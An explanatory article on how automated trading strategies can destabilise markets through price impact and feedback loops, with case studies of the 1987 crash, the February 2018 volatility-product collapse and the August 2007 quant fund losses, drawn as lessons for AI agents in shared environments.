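# Automated agents that destabilise the environments they act in: lessons from algorithmic trading failures

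## How an automated order changes the market it trades in

Algorithmic trading is the use of computer programs to buy and sell financial assets. Some programs choose which assets to hold. Others, called execution algorithms, take a large order that someone else has decided on, split it into small ones and decide when to send them. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) estimates that algorithmic trading made up about a third of US volume, up from almost nothing ten years earlier.

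A financial market is a reactive environment, meaning that an agent's actions change the market and so affect the agent's next decision. For example, a program that sells shares lowers the price of the shares it still has to sell. The effect is usually small, but on several occasions since 1987 automated traders have moved prices far enough to defeat their own purpose. Some sold as a hedge until hedging became impossible, and others drove down the price at which they were selling. These cases also matter outside finance, because companies now deploy AI agents in other settings that react to them and that many agents share.

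### The order book

For each asset, an exchange keeps an order book, a list of standing offers to buy (bids) and sell (asks), sorted by price. Suppose the book for one share looks like this.

| Bid price | Shares wanted | Ask price | Shares offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 200 | $10.02 | 200 |
| $9.99 | 300 | $10.03 | 300 |
| $9.97 | 300 | $10.05 | 300 |
| $9.92 | 400 | $10.10 | 400 |
| $9.80 | 800 | $10.22 | 800 |

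Each entry is a limit order, which names the worst price the trader will accept and waits to be filled. A market order accepts the best price available at once. The exchange fills a market order from the best price outwards and, at equal prices, from the oldest limit order to the newest (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019, *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*). The spread is the gap between the best bid and the best ask, here two cents.

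Now a program sends a market order to sell 1,000 shares. It uses up the bids at $10.00, $9.99 and $9.97 and half of those at $9.92, and the seller collects $9,972. The spread widens to ten cents. If the program sends the same order again before anyone adds new bids, the seller collects only $9,824 and no bids are left in the book. Compared with selling every share at the original $10.00 bid, the first order costs the seller $28 and the second $176.

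Liquidity is how much a trader can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much, and there is less of it than trading volumes suggest. *The endogenous dynamics of markets* (Bouchaud, 2010) estimates that, for a large US company, the unfilled orders in the order book at any instant amount to roughly 1% of a day's volume. A fund that wants to buy 1% of such a company needs something like a thousand separate trades, spread over days, and depends on other traders placing new orders in between.

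Market makers do much of the refilling. These traders earn money by standing ready both to buy and to sell. In the example, a market maker buys at $10.00, sells at $10.02 and keeps the two cents, but it risks losing money on the shares it holds in the meantime if the price keeps falling. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, argue that the cost of staying in the market leads market makers to hold inventories too small to offset a sudden imbalance. When a large enough sell order arrives, the price has to drop far enough to persuade reluctant buyers to take more. Market makers can also cancel their bids. *Endogenous Liquidity Crises* (2019) reports that both market orders and cancellations increase after large price changes, so the book tends to be thinnest when traders most need to sell.

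Many market makers are programs, and on ordinary days automation has made trading cheaper. The evidence from Hendershott and colleagues is good because it comes from a natural experiment. Until early 2003, specialists at the New York Stock Exchange published the best bid and ask by hand. The exchange then automated the job for different stocks at different times, so trading programs got faster information about some stocks before others. Spreads narrowed for large companies, though the suppliers of liquidity kept part of the gain. For smaller companies the study found no significant effect, perhaps because it lacked statistical power.

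The experiment covers the introduction of one system and provides little evidence about panics. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, reviewed the subject more broadly in its *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020). The report says that algorithmic trading improves liquidity in normal conditions, but that some types may worsen periods of stress.

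### Price impact

Price impact is the price change that an order itself causes. In its simplest form it is linear:

Δp = λ × Q

Here Δp is the change in price and Q is net order flow, meaning buying minus selling over a short interval. The coefficient λ is the price change per share, and it is small when the book is deep. If price levels were one cent apart and each held 100 shares, a market order to sell 500 shares would lower the best bid by five cents. With 50 shares at each level, it would lower the bid by ten cents.

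Cont, Kukanov and Stoikov (2010), in *The price impact of order book events*, tested this on 50 US stocks over one month, mostly in ten-second intervals. Their measure of net order flow counts a cancelled bid the same as a sale of equal size, since both remove buying interest. A linear fit to this measure explained on average 65% of the variation in price changes, and λ was roughly inversely proportional to the depth of the book. Part of that fit is automatic, because some of the orders in the measure are themselves the price changes. With those orders excluded for a subsample of stocks, the linear fit still explained 35% to 60%.

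The linear model is a convenient approximation for small orders and short intervals. Bouchaud stresses that the impact of trades fades with time and grows less than proportionally with their size. For large orders, traders often approximate this growth with a square-root law. The linear model is still the easiest way to see how selling can lead to more selling.

### Feedback and its gain

The size of a sale can also depend on how far the price falls, instead of being decided in advance. A common reason is leverage, the use of borrowed money to hold a larger position. In *Preying on Leveraged ETFs*, Zhao (2026) gives the example of a fund that promises investors twice the daily return of a share. The fund starts the day with 100 of investors' capital and 100 of debt, so it holds 200 of the share. If the share falls by 10%, the holding is worth 180. The debt is still 100, so the capital has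 shrunk to 80 and the holding is now 2.25 times the capital. To return to twice the capital, the fund must sell 20 of the share in a market that has just fallen.

Lenders put other borrowers in a similar position by capping their leverage. The caps make sense for each borrower, but *Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle* (2015) describes how they force investors to sell into falling markets, which tightens the caps further. In the simulations of *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility* (2009), funds steady a share's price by buying as it falls, until they hit the leverage limit and have to sell as it falls further. *A proposal for impact-adjusted valuation* (2012) shows that selling at first raises leverage, even as the position shrinks, because the seller's own price impact lowers the value of the shares it has not yet sold.

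A loop in which a price move triggers trades that push the price further the same way is positive feedback. Its strength is a single number. Suppose that a one-unit fall in the price causes traders to sell b shares, and that each share sold lowers the price by λ. The one-unit fall then produces a further fall of

g = λ × b

which is the feedback gain. Let some outside event, such as bad news, lower the price by s. The selling it triggers lowers the price by gs, the selling which that triggers lowers it by g²s, and so on:

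total fall = s + gs + g²s + g³s + … = s / (1 − g), if g is below one.

A shorter derivation gives the same result. If T is the whole fall, the part after the initial shock s is gT. Then T = s + gT, so T = s/(1 − g).

If a shock lowers the price by 1% and the gain is 0.5, the successive falls are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and the price ends 2% down. With a gain of 0.9, they are 1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on, and the price ends 10% down. The loop also takes far longer to die out, with the first ten falls adding up to only about 6.5%. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), a study of AI agents that manage clients' savings, uses the same formula and checks it by simulating the rounds of selling. A gain of 0.95 multiplied the shock by about 20, so moving from 0.9 to 0.95, which looks like a small change in the market, doubles the total fall.

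When the gain is exactly one, each fall is as large as the last, and when it is above one, each fall is larger. In either case the sum of the falls has no limit. Real declines stop because of factors outside the loop. Forced sellers run out of things to sell, outside buyers arrive, or the exchange pauses trading with a circuit breaker.

Zhao measured gains for funds like the one in the example. In the US single-stock cases, the gain was between 0.03 and 0.10, enough to add at most about a tenth to a price move, except for MicroStrategy, where it was 0.22. In Korea, where sixteen such funds opened in May 2026, the gain averaged 0.25 for Samsung Electronics and 0.51 for SK Hynix, a chipmaker. By the simple formula, a gain of 0.51 doubles a shock. Zhao's full model, which also includes speculators who trade ahead of the funds and against them, estimates SK Hynix's annualised volatility at 136.7%,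 compared with 100.0% if the funds were negligibly small.

Measuring feedback across whole markets requires stronger assumptions. *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012) estimated how many further price changes each price change triggers, and attributed more than 70% of moves in US markets since 2007 to earlier moves rather than to news. This ratio counts price changes regardless of their size, so it is related to g but cannot replace it. It also depends on the statistical model used to distinguish price changes triggered by earlier ones from those caused by news.

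The gain also changes with market conditions. *Excitability of High-Frequency Positive Feedback* (Bainier, Fyon and colleagues, 2026) models stop-loss orders, which automatically sell once the price falls to a set level, in this case one defined relative to a moving average of recent prices. In a slow decline the average falls along with the price and little selling is triggered, but a fast decline of the same size can trigger many orders at once and start a runaway fall, because the average doesn't have time to adjust. Kohli points out that if each extra share sold moves the price less than the one before, the gain drops as selling mounts and a cascade limits itself. Over the range of adoption Kohli simulated, this prevented a runaway cascade, although the gain rose again whenever volatility did.

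### Why past prices do not reveal the problem

Traders usually test a program on historical data, or backtest it, before they let it trade. The data contain everyone's orders except the program's own. In the simplest version, the program trades at the recorded price whatever the size of its order, which amounts to setting λ, and therefore g, to zero. A rule that would start a cascade in a live market can therefore pass the test.

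More careful tests replay the recorded orders one by one and let the program's orders use up the standing bids and asks. Balch and colleagues replayed an hour of orders for one stock and inserted a single market order twice the size of the best quote, as a purchase in 100 runs and as a sale in another 100. The price jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path, because the later orders did not respond to the inserted one. They then placed a large order in an artificial market of 100 simple trading programs that responded to market activity. They ran each simulation twice with the same random numbers, once with the order and once without. With the order, the price settled at a new level.

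It is hard to prove which result is closer to the truth, because nobody can rerun a real market without the order. Balch and colleagues note that lasting impact agrees better with existing models. *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (2023) also objects to replay because the people behind the later orders might not have placed them in the changed market, and because the more the program trades, the less the record resembles what would have happened.

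*Interpretable ML for High-Frequency Execution* (2023) rejects testing with very small orders as a solution, because the program will trade in larger ones once it goes live. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) still faces the problem, since it replays stock-index futures trading, so the market cannot react to the program's orders. It treats this as a mild problem when the program accounts for 4.5% of trading, but considers the assumption of no reaction strained at 6.9%.

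### Three routes to self-defeat

An agent's own orders can move the price against it. The seller in the order book lost $176 on its second thousand shares solely because of its own selling. A single trader has most control over this route, since it can trade more slowly, trade less, or avoid rules that require it to sell when the price falls.

Similar agents can also act together, and because their gains add up, caution by each one may not be enough. If ten funds trade the same share, each with a gain of 0.09, any one of them alone would turn a 1% shock into a 1.1% fall, and its managers could reasonably call it safe. Together they have a gain of 0.9 and turn the same shock into a 10% fall. An eleventh fund would raise the gain to 0.99 and the fall, on paper, to 100%, and no fund could detect this by examining its own program.

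Crowding occurs when many traders hold similar positions, so that one trader's exit causes losses for the rest. Monoculture, in which many agents rely on the same model, data or rule, can cause crowding. Kohli estimates that AI wealth agents built on today's few consumer chatbot models would have only about as much diversity of views as two independent investors, however many clients they served. In Kohli's simulations, the shared models mostly produced crowding in individual securities. Market-wide selling came from automatic risk rules that made many agents cut their holdings at the same time.

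The remaining route, a fault that sends unintended orders, needs no feedback. A program that repeats an order by mistake may keep doing so at any price, so the loss depends largely on how long it runs before someone uses a kill switch, a mechanism that blocks one trader's new orders and cancels those outstanding. The faulty orders are an outside shock to every other program in the market, and the gain determines how far the price then falls.

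## Strategies that must trade with the price move: portfolio insurance in 1987 and inverse volatility funds in 2018

Some strategies have to sell after every price fall to limit their losses. In the 1980s the largest of these was portfolio insurance, which US pension funds and other institutions used to protect their shareholdings. A computer model calculated how much of a fund should be in shares at each level of the market, and the fund sold as the market fell and bought as it rose. The rule was reasonable for any one fund, but in October 1987 the insured funds together had far more to sell than other investors were ready to buy, and their selling probably deepened the fall.

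### How portfolio insurance works

A put option is the right to sell an asset at a fixed price. An investor who owns shares and also buys a put at today's price keeps any later gains, less the cost of the put, and can lose no more than that cost. *An Introduction to Portfolio Insurance* (Abken, 1987) explains that large funds rarely did this because exchange-traded puts on stock indices lasted nine months at most and came with few choices of fixed price. According to option-pricing theory, a fund can instead reproduce the payoff of shares plus a put by continually adjusting its mix of shares and cash.

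Constant-proportion portfolio insurance, a simplified version of the strategy, shows how the adjustment works. The fund chooses a floor, the lowest wealth it will accept, and its cushion is its wealth above that floor. It holds shares worth a fixed multiple of the cushion and keeps the rest of its wealth in cash. With wealth of 100, a floor of 80 and a multiple of 3, the cushion is 20 and the fund holds 60 in shares. Suppose the market falls by 10% twice.

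| | Shares | Cash | Wealth | Cushion | Target for shares | Sale needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 100 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| After the first fall | 54 | 40 | 94 | 14 | 42 | 12 |
| After the second fall | 37.8 | 52 | 89.8 | 9.8 | 29.4 | 8.4 |

The first fall costs the fund 6, which shrinks the cushion to 14 and the target to 42. The fund still holds 54, so it sells 12. More generally, if the multiplier is m and the fund holds shares worth E, a market return of r changes the holding by Er and the target by mEr. The fund must therefore trade

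(m − 1) × E × r

which here is 2 × 60 × (−10%), a sale of 12. Kohli, who compares AI wealth agents with portfolio insurance, uses the same expression. A higher multiplier gives the fund more of the gains in a rising market, but makes it sell more in a falling one.

The floor holds only if the fund can trade as the market falls. If the market dropped by a third before the fund could sell anything, the 60 in shares would lose 20 and the cushion would be gone. Any larger drop would leave the fund below its floor. The calculation also assumes that the fund's own sales don't change the price.

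Tests on historical prices did little to reveal either problem. Abken simulated insured versions of a portfolio that tracked the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. In 1974, the uninsured portfolio lost 25.9%, while a version with a floor 5% below its starting value lost only 3.3%. The same kind of insurance cost 7 percentage points of return in 1986, when the insured portfolio gained 12.7% and the uninsured one gained 19.7%. But like other backtests, the simulation left out the effect of the insured funds' own selling on prices.

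### The crash of October 1987

The fullest account is the report of the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), or Brady Commission, which worked largely from records of individual transactions. It reports that portfolio insurance covered between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares, after growing more than fourfold in 1987. Pension funds that adopted it typically put more money into shares than before because they trusted that they could sell quickly, and this helped push the market up. The typical model required a fund to sell more than a fifth of its shares after a 10% fall. The fund in the example above sells 12 out of 60, exactly a fifth, so its multiplier of 3 is close to what funds used.

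Most insurers sold stock index futures rather than the shares themselves. These contracts rise and fall in value with an index, so insurers who had sold them would gain when the index fell, offsetting losses on the shares. Futures were quicker and cheaper to trade, and several insurers had no access to their clients' shares.

The decline began on Wednesday 14 October, when the US government announced a larger trade deficit than the markets expected and members of Congress moved to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers. By Friday's close the market was down about 10%. On the Commission's lowest estimate, the insurers' models had by then required $12 billion of sales, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. One client learned over the weekend that it should sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

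Other traders could see the backlog building. Some large institutions sold ahead of the insurers, hoping to buy back at lower prices. A few mutual funds also had to sell because customers were withdrawing money.

On Monday 19 October, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by 22.6% and S&P 500 futures fell by 29%. Portfolio insurers sold $4 billion of futures, more than 40% of the day's volume excluding trades by the exchange's own market makers. Three insurers sold $2.8 billion of that. Insurers also sold close to $2 billion of shares directly on the New York Stock Exchange, more than half of it for a single institution that sent thirteen batches of almost $100 million each before stopping at about 2 p.m.

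The pressure on futures reached the stock market through index arbitrage, in which traders buy either futures or the underlying shares, whichever is cheaper, and sell the other. This normally keeps the two prices close. After about 2 p.m. on the Monday, delays in the stock exchange's electronic order system made the trade too risky, and many arbitrageurs stopped. The futures market lost some of its regular buyers, and futures prices fell far below the value of the underlying shares. Investors who might have bought shares saw the low futures price and held off. Almost 300 points of the Dow's 508-point fall came in the last hour and a quarter of trading.

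Cheap futures also weakened the hedge, since an insurer that sold them locked in a price well below the current value of the shares it was protecting. Abken reports that one prominent insurer hesitated, hoping the gap would close, but it did not, and the firm eventually sold fewer than half of the contracts its programs called for. The Commission estimates that the insurers' formulas required between $20 billion and $30 billion of sales during the crash. Using the Commission's tables, Kyle and Obizhaeva's *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (2023) puts actual sales at $13.75 billion over four trading days. Many funds thus went through the worst of the fall with more exposure to shares than their rule allowed.

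Accounts of the resulting losses conflict. Abken, writing within weeks of the crash, says that insured portfolios fell below their floors. Mark Rubinstein, in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash* (1988), says that most programs kept to their minimum returns, although many did worse than expected. He helped to invent the strategy and was a principal of a firm that sold it, so he had reason to present the results favourably. He also argues that differences in the programs' results depended more on the hedges already in place than on how much the programs traded during the crash. A fund that had hedged half its shares beforehand probably did better than one that still had most of its selling to do. The product lost much of its appeal, and by late 1987, according to Abken, insured assets had reportedly fallen by half.

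The Commission recommended coordinated circuit breakers, which US exchanges later adopted. It blamed much of the trouble on an "illusion of liquidity". Portfolio insurers had watched the market absorb ordinary sales easily and adopted strategies that needed far more buyers than it could supply.

### How much did portfolio insurance explain?

Only about 3% of publicly traded US shares changed hands in the four days of trading up to the close on 19 October, but the market lost about $1 trillion in value. Defenders of portfolio insurance argued that so little selling could not have done so much damage. Kyle and Obizhaeva quote Rubinstein and his co-inventor, Hayne Leland, who found it implausible that insurers could have lowered prices by 20% on 19 October by selling 0.2% of the value of the US stock market. Rubinstein separately estimated that insurers contributed perhaps 12% of the day's change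 in net sold positions, and thought this was unlikely to be substantial compared with worries about deficits, the dollar and the market system.

The official reports disagreed too. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, blamed a sudden change in investors' perceptions. Its *Summary of Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988) denies that technical trading strategies started the wave of selling on the futures markets. The SEC called futures trading and related strategies "a significant factor" in the decline but did not treat them as the only cause.

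In *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*, Shiller (1988) quotes the SEC's conclusion but puts more weight on psychology. His survey of investors just after the crash found that 5.5% of institutions used portfolio insurance, while 10.2% had some policy of selling to stop losses. He thought portfolio insurance partly formalised what cautious investors had long done by instinct. About a third of individual investors and half of the institutions also reported thinking or talking about the 1929 crash in the days before the 1987 one. But these are percentages of respondents, and a handful of very large sellers dominated the trading in October 1987. Fischer Black, who helped to create modern option-pricing theory, observed that all the very large sellers of 19 October seemed to be using strategies of selling after a fall.

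Foreign markets are harder to reconcile with the theory, because they also fell but had little portfolio insurance. London was down 10% by midday on the Monday, before the main US markets opened, and Tokyo and London then fell by almost 15% overnight. The Brady Commission thought such reactions predictable given the dominance of US shares. London's early fall was also a delayed reaction to New York's record points loss on the Friday, when a storm had closed the London market. Prices could evidently collapse without local portfolio insurers, but it is much less clear how far New York would have fallen without them.

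In *Comments on the Market Crash* (1988), Leland and Rubinstein acknowledged that theory had not kept up with events. They concluded that anyone who blames the crash on either a panic or a few large traders must "strongly reject the standard model". Leland then helped develop an alternative in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (Gennotte and Leland, 1990), in which investors use prices to help judge what shares are worth. When portfolio insurers sell, other investors can mistake the falling price for a sign that somebody has bad news. They then lower their own estimates instead of buying the cheaper shares, and the price can drop suddenly even when there is relatively little hedging. The model shows that sales that seem too small to cause a crash could in principle do so, but it does not establish what happened in 1987.

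Kyle and Obizhaeva estimate the price impact of the insurers' selling by scaling up an estimate from about 400,000 large orders in individual US stocks between 2001 and 2005. They adjust for how fast trading proceeds in each market. By their reckoning, one day in index futures corresponds to about 225 days in a less active individual stock, so selling 5% of a day's volume in futures is like selling more than eleven days' volume in the stock. On this basis, the insurers' $13.75 billion of sales, about two-thirds of a normal day's combined trading in shares and futures, would lower prices by 16.8%. The conventional assumption, that selling 1% of the market lowers prices by 1%, implies a fall of only 0.63%. Prices actually fell 32% from Wednesday to Tuesday.

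The method is rough. It predicts a fall of 46% for the crash of October 1929, when the actual fall was 25%. Albert Kyle also served on the Brady Commission's staff, so the study is not wholly independent of the report it supports. Still, the study shows that the argument that the sales were too small to explain the crash depends on an assumption about price impact that may be wrong by a factor of more than twenty.

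The feedback gain depends heavily on that factor. On the Commission's lower figures, each 1% fall in the market required insurers to sell about $1.2 billion. With the conventional impact estimate, this selling lowers the market by roughly another 0.05%, a gain of 0.05. With Kyle and Obizhaeva's estimate, it lowers the market by roughly another 1.5%, a gain of 1.5, which is enough for a runaway fall. Insurers carried out less than a third of the required sales in the first three days, which on the same rough arithmetic brings the gain below 0.5. Their slow selling restrained the loop for a while but left the backlog that other traders exploited.

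Most likely, bad news and fear started the decline, and selling by portfolio insurers and by traders who anticipated it made the decline much larger. According to Jacobs Levy Equity Management (2001), an investment firm critical of the strategy, Leland and Rubinstein eventually accepted that portfolio insurance had contributed to the crash.

### Why a leveraged fund and an inverse fund make the same trade

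In February 2018 a similar rule caused trouble in a much smaller market. The VIX index uses option prices to measure how much investors expect the S&P 500 to fluctuate over the next month. It usually jumps when shares fall. Traders can bet on it with VIX futures, and by 2018 ordinary investors could do so through exchange-traded products, which trade like shares. Leveraged products multiplied the daily return on the futures. Inverse products paid the opposite of that return, so they made money when markets stayed calm or became calmer.

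Both kinds of fund must trade every day to deliver their stated multiple of the daily return. A fund with assets A and leverage L starts the day with a futures position worth LA, where L is 2 for a fund that doubles the daily return and −1 for an inverse fund. The futures then return r.

- The position is now worth LA(1 + r).
- The fund's assets are A(1 + Lr).
- To restore its leverage, the fund needs a position of LA(1 + Lr).

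The necessary trade is the difference between the needed and the actual position:

LA(1 + Lr) − LA(1 + r) = L(L − 1)rA

For the fund described earlier, with capital of 100, twice the daily return and a 10% fall, the formula gives 2 × 1 × (−10%) × 100, or the same sale of 20. The formula also applies to portfolio insurance with a floor of zero, a multiplier of L and a holding of LA.

For an inverse fund, L(L − 1) is (−1) × (−2) = 2, so after a rise of r the fund must buy 2rA. Suppose the fund has assets of $100 and is therefore short $100 of futures. If the futures rise by 10%, the fund loses $10 and has $90 left. Its short position has grown to $110, so it must buy $20 of futures to bring the position down to $90. A fund that targets twice the daily return and has the same assets would also have to buy $20. The investors in the two funds have made opposite bets, but both funds must buy after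 a rise and sell after a fall.

An inverse fund also has a breaking point. If the futures double within a day, the whole of A is gone.

### 5 February 2018

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, reconstructed the episode in *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018). The main leveraged and inverse volatility products held about $4 billion at the end of 2017. That was tiny compared with the stock market, but the entire VIX futures market had only about 590,000 open contracts. The best-known inverse products were XIV, a note issued by Credit Suisse, and SVXY, a fund run by ProShares.

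On Monday 5 February the S&P 500 fell by about 4% and the VIX rose by 20 points, its largest daily rise since the 1987 crash. The VIX had been rising since the previous trading day, so traders knew that both kinds of product would need to buy futures shortly before 4.15 p.m., when the products published their asset values. Other traders appear to have started bidding prices up around 3.30 p.m. Every further rise increased the amount the products had to buy. At 4.08 p.m., 115,862 contracts traded in one minute at highly inflated prices, which the BIS puts at roughly a quarter of the market.

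XIV lost 84% of its value. Its terms allowed the issuer, Credit Suisse, to end the product after a one-day loss of 80% or more, and the bank did so. In *The Tail has Wagged the Dog*, the investment adviser RCM Alternatives estimates that products betting against volatility held roughly $3.7 billion in total, of which two products lost $3.1 billion.

There is good evidence that the products' trading caused much of the spike. The BIS used a model to estimate how much expectations of future volatility had risen. The VIX rose by far more, and the BIS attributes most of the excess to trading in options and VIX futures. The estimate depends on the model being right, but the burst of buying just before the deadline supports it. *Is the tail wagging the dog?* (Maizels, 2018), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, adds that measures of volatility in interest rates and currencies moved much less.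 A general change of mood should have affected those measures too.

The disturbance also spread back to shares, because dealers who sold VIX futures to the products hedged by selling S&P 500 futures. That afternoon, peaks and troughs in VIX futures came before those in S&P 500 futures, which is consistent with some of the selling pressure on shares coming from the VIX futures market. The products' purchases of VIX futures could therefore lower share prices, which normally raises the VIX.

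Augustin, Cheng and Van den Bergen (2021), in *Volmageddon and the Failure of Short Volatility Products*, attribute the collapse to the combination of rebalancing and market concentration. The products held such a large share of VIX futures that their own purchases raised the price substantially, which reduced their assets and forced them to buy again. They liken the losses to those of portfolio insurance. Central Bank News (2018) reported that Claudio Borio of the BIS drew the same parallel at the time.

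### Why a well-known rule was still dangerous

The strategies behind both episodes were publicly known. Kyle and Obizhaeva note that market participants had discussed the danger of a meltdown from portfolio insurance before the crash, but most economists dismissed it because they believed that large sales had little effect on prices. Anyone could calculate the volatility products' trades from their fixed daily objective. According to RCM Alternatives, one person involved with the products told Bloomberg, "Everybody knew that this was a huge problem."

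Each fund's trading rule stayed the same as the fund grew, but the rule's effect on the market increased. If the products' purchases move the futures price in proportion to the size of the purchases, an inverse fund's feedback gain is twice the fund's assets multiplied by the price impact per dollar. A fund with $10 million therefore has a hundredth of the gain of a fund with $1 billion. In stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a former member of the Brady Commission's staff makes the same point about 1987, recalling that the firms behind portfolio insurance had sold it to too many investors.

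The market could also absorb only a limited amount of trading in the time available. The portfolio insurers had several days and still fell behind on their selling. The volatility products kept to their schedule, but this concentrated their buying in the minutes when the fewest traders were likely to sell to them at a low price.

One proposed remedy is sunshine trading, in which a trader announces a large order before sending it. If crashes happen partly because investors mistake hedging for informed selling, as in Gennotte and Leland's model, an announcement should help, because potential buyers learn that the seller has no bad news and have time to raise money. A pension fund that announces on Monday that it will sell $500 million of shares on Wednesday, whatever the price, may attract enough buyers to get a better price than it would without warning.

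In principle, the announcement has to reach everyone, because a leak to a few traders can have the opposite effect. On 22 October 1987, three days after the crash, S&P 500 futures fell by 22% at the opening as a broker executed large sell orders, which the press attributed to the investor George Soros. The price recovered within about two hours. Kyle and Obizhaeva note that a pension fund using the same clearing firm sold almost exactly the same number of contracts that morning, and they think this suggests a leak or coordination. Soros's fund sued the broker, alleging that traders had conspired to hold the price down while the fund's orders were being filled.

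In 2018 the information was available to everybody, but it did not help, mainly because the products had in effect announced a formula that made the size of their orders depend on the price. If the futures are up by 10% in mid-afternoon, traders can calculate that an inverse fund with $1 billion of assets will buy $200 million of them. If those traders buy enough to push the rise to 20%, the fund has to buy $400 million. Their own buying has doubled the fund's order, and they can sell to it at the higher price. If the order had been fixed at $200 million, they would have had less to gain and a greater risk of being left with futures that nobody wanted.

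The deadline made it safer for traders to buy ahead of the products. The products had to buy before 4.15 p.m. at whatever price they could get, and could not wait for more sellers. Traders willing to sell to them also had to consider that the price might go much higher first. In 1987, the large institutions that sold ahead of the insurers had similarly relied on the insurers selling however low the price went.

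Shiller had suggested that publicity might instead help to offset the mispricing that portfolio insurance caused. Because portfolio insurers turned an instinctive habit into a visible formula, other investors could more easily recognise the mispricing and trade against it. That is plausible while the forced trades are small compared with the money available to take the other side, but by the afternoon of 5 February 2018 they were too large. Augustin and colleagues therefore favour a different kind of disclosure, according to the CFA Institute's summary of their paper. Issuers would publish the share of the futures market that their products hold, so that investors and regulators could see the concentration growing before a price move made the trades unavoidable.

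## Similar strategies unwinding together: quantitative equity funds in August 2007

In August 2007, several of the most successful US hedge funds lost large sums within days. Hedge funds are private investment funds that can borrow heavily and bet on falling prices. The funds in trouble that week were mostly quantitative, meaning that computer models chose their trades. They probably lost money because many of them held similar shares, and none of them could see how similar their holdings were. In 1987 and 2018, the troubled funds followed known rules, so other traders could estimate what they would have to buy or sell.

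### Buying losers and selling winners

Many of the funds were market-neutral. Such a fund buys some shares and shorts an equal value of others, meaning it borrows and sells them in the hope of buying them back for less. If the whole market falls by 5%, the fund's gains on the shares it has shorted roughly cancel its losses on the shares it owns, so its profit depends on whether the shares it owns do better than the ones it has shorted.

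Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple version of this strategy. Each day it buys the shares that did worst the day before and shorts those that did best. The weight of share i is

wᵢ = −(Rᵢ − Rₘ) / N

where Rᵢ is the share's return on the previous day, Rₘ is the average return and N is the number of shares. If the average share rose by 1% and one share fell by 3%, that share is four points behind, and the strategy buys twice as much of it as of a share two points behind.

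This contrarian strategy makes money when the previous day's price moves partly reverse. They often do, because hurried sellers push prices down temporarily, and a fund using the strategy then acts as a market maker. The strategy loses money when prices keep moving in the same direction, for example while a large fund sells its holdings over several days.

Before trading costs, the strategy's average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.15% in 2006. Khandani and Lo attributed this to competition, better technology and calmer markets. Funds made up for the lower returns by borrowing more. For a market-neutral fund, leverage is the total of its long and short positions divided by its capital. Ordinary US rules allow 2:1, or $1 long and $1 short for each $1 of capital. A fund needed leverage of almost 8:1 in 2006 to earn what the strategy had earned at 2:1 in 1998.

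### The week of 6 August

By July 2007, losses on subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) had ruined two funds run by the investment bank Bear Stearns. The losses had little effect on most shares outside the financial sector. The table shows the simulated strategy's returns in the second week of August.

| | Strategy at 2:1 | Strategy at 8:1 | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 August | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
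| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

The index rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, and there was almost no sign of trouble outside the quantitative funds, but the strategy lost about 16% over the two days at 8:1 leverage. On Thursday the wider market fell too, and the strategy's total losses passed a quarter of its capital. It recovered most of them on Friday. A fund that kept all its positions would have ended the week down 1.7% if the daily returns are added, or 5.5% if they are compounded.

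Real funds reported losses on a similar scale. In a follow-up paper, also called *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) quote *Wall Street Journal* reports that a fund run by Highbridge was down 18% by the Wednesday, Tykhe Capital's largest fund had lost about 20% that month, and Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund had lost more than 30% in a week.

### The unwind hypothesis

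Khandani and Lo's unwind hypothesis is that at least one large fund or bank trading desk closed out a market-neutral portfolio quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgages. It sold the shares it owned and bought back those it had shorted, which moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Those funds then cut their own positions to limit their losses, which moved prices further.

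The pattern of prices supports this explanation. Share indices rose on the Tuesday and Wednesday, so large funds that only owned shares were probably not the sellers. The losses were worst in some groups of medium-sized companies, which offer quantitative funds the best balance between profit and trading costs. The rebound also suggests that the selling had pushed prices away from their usual level only temporarily, whereas bad news about the companies would have had a more lasting effect.

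All this evidence is indirect. Khandani and Lo could observe prices, trading volumes and some funds' reported returns, but not who sold, what the funds held or how much they had borrowed. They therefore cannot tell whether a lender forced the first sale or several managers separately decided to reduce their risk. In 2007 they assumed that some professionals already knew the answer. By 2008 they doubted that even the people involved had understood what was happening.

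The follow-up paper tests the hypothesis on about 805 million trades in the shares of 1,500 US companies between July and September 2007. It ranks the companies by five measures that quantitative funds commonly use, such as earnings relative to share price, and checks how well the rankings explain differences in how heavily the shares traded. The rankings explained more than 10% of the variation in early August, compared with less than 5% at any time before July. Somebody was evidently trading large portfolios built on measures like these. Portfolios based on three of the five measures had been losing value since the start of July, so the selling may have begun weeks before the crisis.

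Liquidity had also worsened. On 26 July, a trade of a given size moved prices about one and a half times as far as on 2 July. Khandani and Lo express the same change by calculating that a $5,000 trade now had the impact that a $353,000 trade had earlier. That comparison depends on their formula, in which impact grows only with the logarithm of the trade's size.

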